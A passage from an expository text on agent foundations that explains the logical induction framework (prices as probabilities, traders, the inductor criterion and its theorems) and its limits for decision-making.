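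The strategies in these results are computable in the limit too, but the players must share one oracle. Different reflective oracles can select different equilibria, such as driving on the left or on the right, so two drivers with different oracles could each make a sensible choice and still collide.

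## Logical induction: coherence reached only in the limit

No program can compute probabilities that are coherent over PA, so an agent that runs on a computer has to violate coherence somewhere. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) allows the agent to do so every day, provided that nobody with limited computing power can keep making money from its mistakes forever.

"Logical Induction" starts from the rule that no Dutch book should work against a rational agent. This test is implausibly strong for an agent that is still thinking, because a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. Somebody who has worked out the 87,653rd digit of π can win money from anyone who hasn't, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe from every such bet.

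Requiring coherence only in the limit is too weak by itself. A program could give a theorem any probability it liked until it found a proof, and then switch to 1. *Inductive Coherence*, an earlier paper that shares a first author with *Logical Induction*, was a first attempt to ask for more. Garrabrant and colleagues considered programs that revise their probabilities in rounds, and imposed three conditions there:

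- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each sentence in a sequence provably implies the next, the probability given to the nth sentence in round n converges.
- If PA proves, for each n, that exactly one of φ<sub>n</sub>, ψ<sub>n</sub> and χ<sub>n</sub> is true, their probabilities in round n approach a total of 1.

A program must be able to write down the nth sentence of each sequence in time polynomial in n, but the proofs may be vastly longer. If every φ<sub>n</sub> is a theorem, PA proves that exactly one of φ<sub>n</sub>, ⊥ and ⊥ is true. By the first and third conditions, the probability of φ<sub>n</sub> in round n therefore approaches 1, whether or not the program assigning the probabilities has had time to find the proof. The conditions also imply coherence in the limit, but they don't require sensible guesses where no proof is available. For example, the probabilities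 of the ten possible values of a remote digit of π must add up to about 1, but they need not each be about a tenth. Logical induction implies all three conditions and much more.

### A market in sentences

The agent's probabilities are prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and a price of 70 cents on day n means that the agent will buy or sell shares in φ at 70 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow process reveals theorems. By day n, for example, it might have revealed every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

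A trader is a rule that produces buy and sell orders each day. The orders may depend on all prices so far, including today's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't make a trader switch abruptly from buying to selling. A trader matters only if a program can write down its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

A trader's holdings have a value in each plausible world. A plausible world on day n is any assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published by then true. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses, across all days and the worlds plausible on them, are bounded but its possible gains are not.

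**Logical induction criterion.** No trader that a program can compute in polynomial time exploits the market.

Suppose the market always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the theorem appears. From then on, every share is worth a dollar in all plausible worlds. The trader therefore gains 50 cents a day forever, and the market fails the test.

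A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. If a share of Con(PA) costs 20 cents and a share of ¬Con(PA) costs 30, ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth $10 in every plausible world, so the trader doesn't need an opinion about whether PA is consistent.

### Setting the prices

The main theorem is that for any computable process that publishes theorems, a program can compute prices that meet the criterion. The construction has three parts.

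1. **Budgets.** Given a trader and a budget of b dollars, the program scales down the trader's orders so that it can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
2. **A trading firm.** The program lists all the polynomial-time traders and lets the kth one start on day k. It combines them, with every possible whole-dollar budget, into one firm, giving trader k with budget b the weight 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. The firm's total loss is limited, and if any single trader exploits the market, so does the firm.
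3. **A market maker.** Each day the program looks at the firm's strategy and chooses prices at which the firm can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars in any world.

Over all days the firm gains less than a dollar, so it doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no trader does.

As with the reflection principle, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist in part 3. Given any prices for the sentences the firm trades, an adjustment adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell) and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Since the firm's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The program finds a close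 enough approximation by trying one set of fractions after another.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time abysmal but give no figure for it, which depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. As described, the search must consider 2<sup>m</sup> combinations of truth values to check a single set of prices for m sentences. They offer the algorithm as a theoretical ideal, like Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable method for predicting observations, which is impractical but has influenced practical methods.

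Nobody can calculate how long to wait for good prices, either. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence, a day after which its price would stay above 99 cents if it were a theorem, and likewise for 99.9 cents, 99.99 cents and so on. One could then decide whether a given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a price that falls below one of these thresholds after the corresponding day. If the sentence is unprovable, such a price eventually appears. But no program can decide theoremhood, so no program can compute these days. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related criticism that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do.

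### What the traders enforce

The theorems about logical inductors all have roughly the same proof. If the prices lacked some good property, a trader could make money from the defect.

For example, prices converge. If the price of the twin prime conjecture kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader who owned at most one share at a time could keep buying at the low price and selling at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time. So a troll who chooses the order of the theorems can't keep a logical inductor's belief swinging for ever, though it could do this to the simple Bayesian agent.

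The limiting prices are also coherent. If the prices of Con(PA) and the equivalent sentence G settled 5 cents apart, a trader could wait for the proof of their equivalence, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one every day. Similar trades enforce the two coherence conditions, so the limit is a mixture of complete consistent extensions of PA.

The more interesting theorems describe prices before the limit. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can't prove that it always does. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the statement that it does so on input n. Each φ<sub>n</sub> is a theorem, because running the program on input n verifies it, but the run may take far longer than n days. Still, the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If it kept dropping below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start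 again. The price must therefore reflect the pattern long before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might begin to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved claim after checking enough earlier ones.

The day-n prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" likewise approach a total of $1, even if the prices don't yet show which is right. If φ<sub>n</sub> is the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, and that digit is so far out that no polynomial-time trader can find a pattern, the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n approaches 10 cents. Much later, when somebody computes the digit, the price of φ<sub>n</sub> moves to $0 or $1.

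It is harder than it sounds to check whether such guesses are good. About 80 per cent of sentences priced near 80 cents are true in the long run, provided that frequency settles down, but it may not. For example, sentences might come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each group are all true or all false, depending on one remote digit of π. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence. But after a group of a billion true sentences, the market's past prices look much too low, and after the next false group they may look much too high.

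### Sentences about today's price

For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χ<sub>n</sub> equivalent to "the price of χ<sub>n</sub> on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are underpriced; otherwise it is false and they are worthless. If a trader could buy below 80 cents and sell at 80 or above, no price would be stable, so the definition requires trades to vary continuously with price.

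With continuous traders, the price of χ<sub>n</sub> on day n approaches 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a precise brain scanner and asks you how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. If you grow confident that the claim is true, you have a reason to doubt it, and if you grow confident that it is false, you have a reason to believe it. Your probability therefore ends up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it below that value.

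This resembles the self-referential sentence H, whose probability had to be exactly 0.3, but the uncertainty about χ<sub>n</sub> lasts only while the market is setting its price. The price on day n is a fraction that a program has computed, so χ<sub>n</sub> is either true or false, and after day n anyone can find out which. The price of χ<sub>n</sub> then moves to $1 or $0.

The market's prices for statements about its own prices are inexact in the same way. The market assigns a probability near 1 to the statement that the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n lies between two bounds if the price is inside them by at least a small margin, and a probability near 0 if it is outside them by at least that margin. Both the margin and the probability's distance from 1 or 0 can shrink to zero as n grows.

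### Why the market stays unsure that PA is consistent

If the price of ¬Con(PA) fell towards zero, a trader with one dollar could buy one share when the price dropped below 50 cents, a second when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but the number of shares it held would grow without limit. Assuming PA is consistent, it never refutes ¬Con(PA), so on every day there would be a plausible world in which all the shares pay out. The trader's possible gains would therefore have no limit, which by definition means that it exploits the market.

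The limiting price of ¬Con(PA) is therefore above $0, and that of Con(PA) is below $1. Every sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes likewise has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1, although the guaranteed distance from those bounds is smaller for sentences that need a longer program to output them.

The trader in this argument never receives any money. Its shares are worthless if PA is consistent, and the criterion credits it with large gains only because no theorem of PA rules them out. The market can therefore take every theorem into account and still assign a true sentence a probability below 1. The plausible worlds include ones corresponding to nonstandard models, and deduction from PA never removes them. Gaifman's condition would remove them, but no computable sequence of probabilities can both satisfy it and be coherent in the limit.

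The market does much better on questions with a deadline. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1. The same is true of ZFC, or any other consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, even if the market is given only theorems of PA. A program that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would also do this, but it would treat inconsistent theories as consistent for a very long time. For any sequence of inconsistent theories that a program can write down quickly, a logical inductor's prices for their consistency approach $0, often long before the contradictions are found.

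This is nearly what Agent 1 needed at the dam. If Agent 0 searches only proofs of up to f(n) symbols, then for each n, "Agent 0 keeps the valve shut" is a theorem that can be proved by running the whole search. A logical inductor would come to assign this statement high probability without running the search.

The logical induction criterion doesn't favour true axioms. For every sentence φ, one can divide the market's price for "φ and ¬Con(PA)" by its price for ¬Con(PA), cap the result at 1, and use it as the new price for φ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these new prices also form a logical inductor, over PA + ¬Con(PA). This inductor has all the properties the criterion guarantees, but its price for ¬Con(PA), the claim that PA is inconsistent, converges to 1.

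### Trusting tomorrow's prices

Let φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, ... be sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time, and let f(n) be a day after n, such as 2<sup>n</sup>, that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). For each day n, let p<sub>n</sub> be a threshold, which may depend on prices in the same continuous way as a trader's orders, and let δ<sub>n</sub> be a small positive width, also computable in polynomial time. Let w<sub>n</sub> be 0 if the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day f(n) is at most p<sub>n</sub>, 1 if it is at least p<sub>n</sub> + δ<sub>n</sub>, and rise linearly in between. Let 1(φ<sub>n</sub>) be 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is true and 0 if not, and let E<sub>n</sub> denote the expected value of a quantity according to the prices on day n.

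**Self-trust theorem.** There are errors ε<sub>n</sub> that shrink to 0 such that, for every n,

E<sub>n</sub>[1(φ<sub>n</sub>) · w<sub>n</sub>] ≥ p<sub>n</sub> · E<sub>n</sub>[w<sub>n</sub>] − ε<sub>n</sub>.

Dividing by E<sub>n</sub>[w<sub>n</sub>] shows roughly that, conditional on later assigning φ a probability above 95 per cent, the market already assigns φ a probability of at least about 95 per cent, even if its present price is low. The division is safe only if E<sub>n</sub>[w<sub>n</sub>] doesn't shrink to 0, because if it does, the error could outweigh everything else.

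The theorem would be false without the gradual weight. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "the market's price for φ<sub>n</sub> on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If that price turns out to be 50 cents or more, φ<sub>n</sub> is false, so the market learns to give almost nothing for "φ<sub>n</sub>, and its later price is at least 50 cents". The market is right not to defer to its later price in that case. If the condition is instead that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the market gives φ<sub>n</sub> a probability of about 50 per cent.

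By Löb's theorem, a consistent system like PA can't prove □φ → φ for every φ. The self-trust theorem doesn't conflict with this, because it is weaker. It covers degrees of belief rather than proofs, allows an error on every particular day, and makes an exception for sentences that depend on the exact price. People also proved this theorem from outside the market, and it doesn't imply that the market assigns probability 1 to a general statement that its later prices are reliable.

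Within those limits, the market on day n can defer to the market on day 2<sup>n</sup>, which can defer to a later one, and so on indefinitely, with no stage needing weaker axioms than the last. But the theorem is about later stages of the same market, so an agent can't use it to decide whether to approve a successor built differently, or to predict what a successor will do with its beliefs.

### From prices to decisions

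FairBot either finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate or finds none. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" as a degree of confidence while the search for a proof continues. The agent would still need a rule for acting on the price, which logical induction doesn't supply. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is not for making decisions, and it doesn't even choose which sentences are worth thinking about.

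The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. A logical inductor whose prices on day 23 are all changed to zero is still a logical inductor. This is a problem for an agent that has to choose on day 23, though not for a mathematician who can wait.

Another concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and always takes the 5. The price of "the agent takes the 10 today" then approaches zero. To estimate the probability of getting ten dollars if it takes the 10, the agent divides the price of "it takes the 10 and gets ten dollars" by the price of "it takes the 10". If these are 0.01 cents and 0.1 cents, the answer is 10 per cent, although the correct figure is 100. The convergence theorems keep the difference between two such prices small, but they give no general guarantee about the ratio when both prices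 approach zero. If the second price is exactly zero, the paper's definition sets the conditional price of everything to 1, so "it gets ten dollars" and "it gets nothing" both come out certain, as they do under the logical if-then in the original five-and-ten problem.

Garrabrant and colleagues had hoped their algorithm would give sensible answers to questions with impossible premises. For example, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might say that certain unusual elliptic curves would exist, not that everything follows. The researchers describe their algorithm's performance on such questions as "interesting but unclear", so it is unsurprising that agents built on logical induction have trouble with the troll bridge problem.

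Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea directly to choices. Roughly, their agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis about rewards infinitely often, and follow the ones whose predictions of high rewards come true. They also prove a folk theorem, which describes the strategies that such agents can converge to when they interact.

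In a repeated five-and-ten problem, the agent would test the hypothesis that taking the 10 yields ten dollars, and the hypothesis would pass. A spurious argument that the 10 is worthless therefore couldn't go untested by keeping the agent from taking the 10. The drawback is that the agent has to run these tests. Like an exploring agent's occasional random choices, they require repeated decisions, so they are a poor way to learn about an action that can be taken only once.
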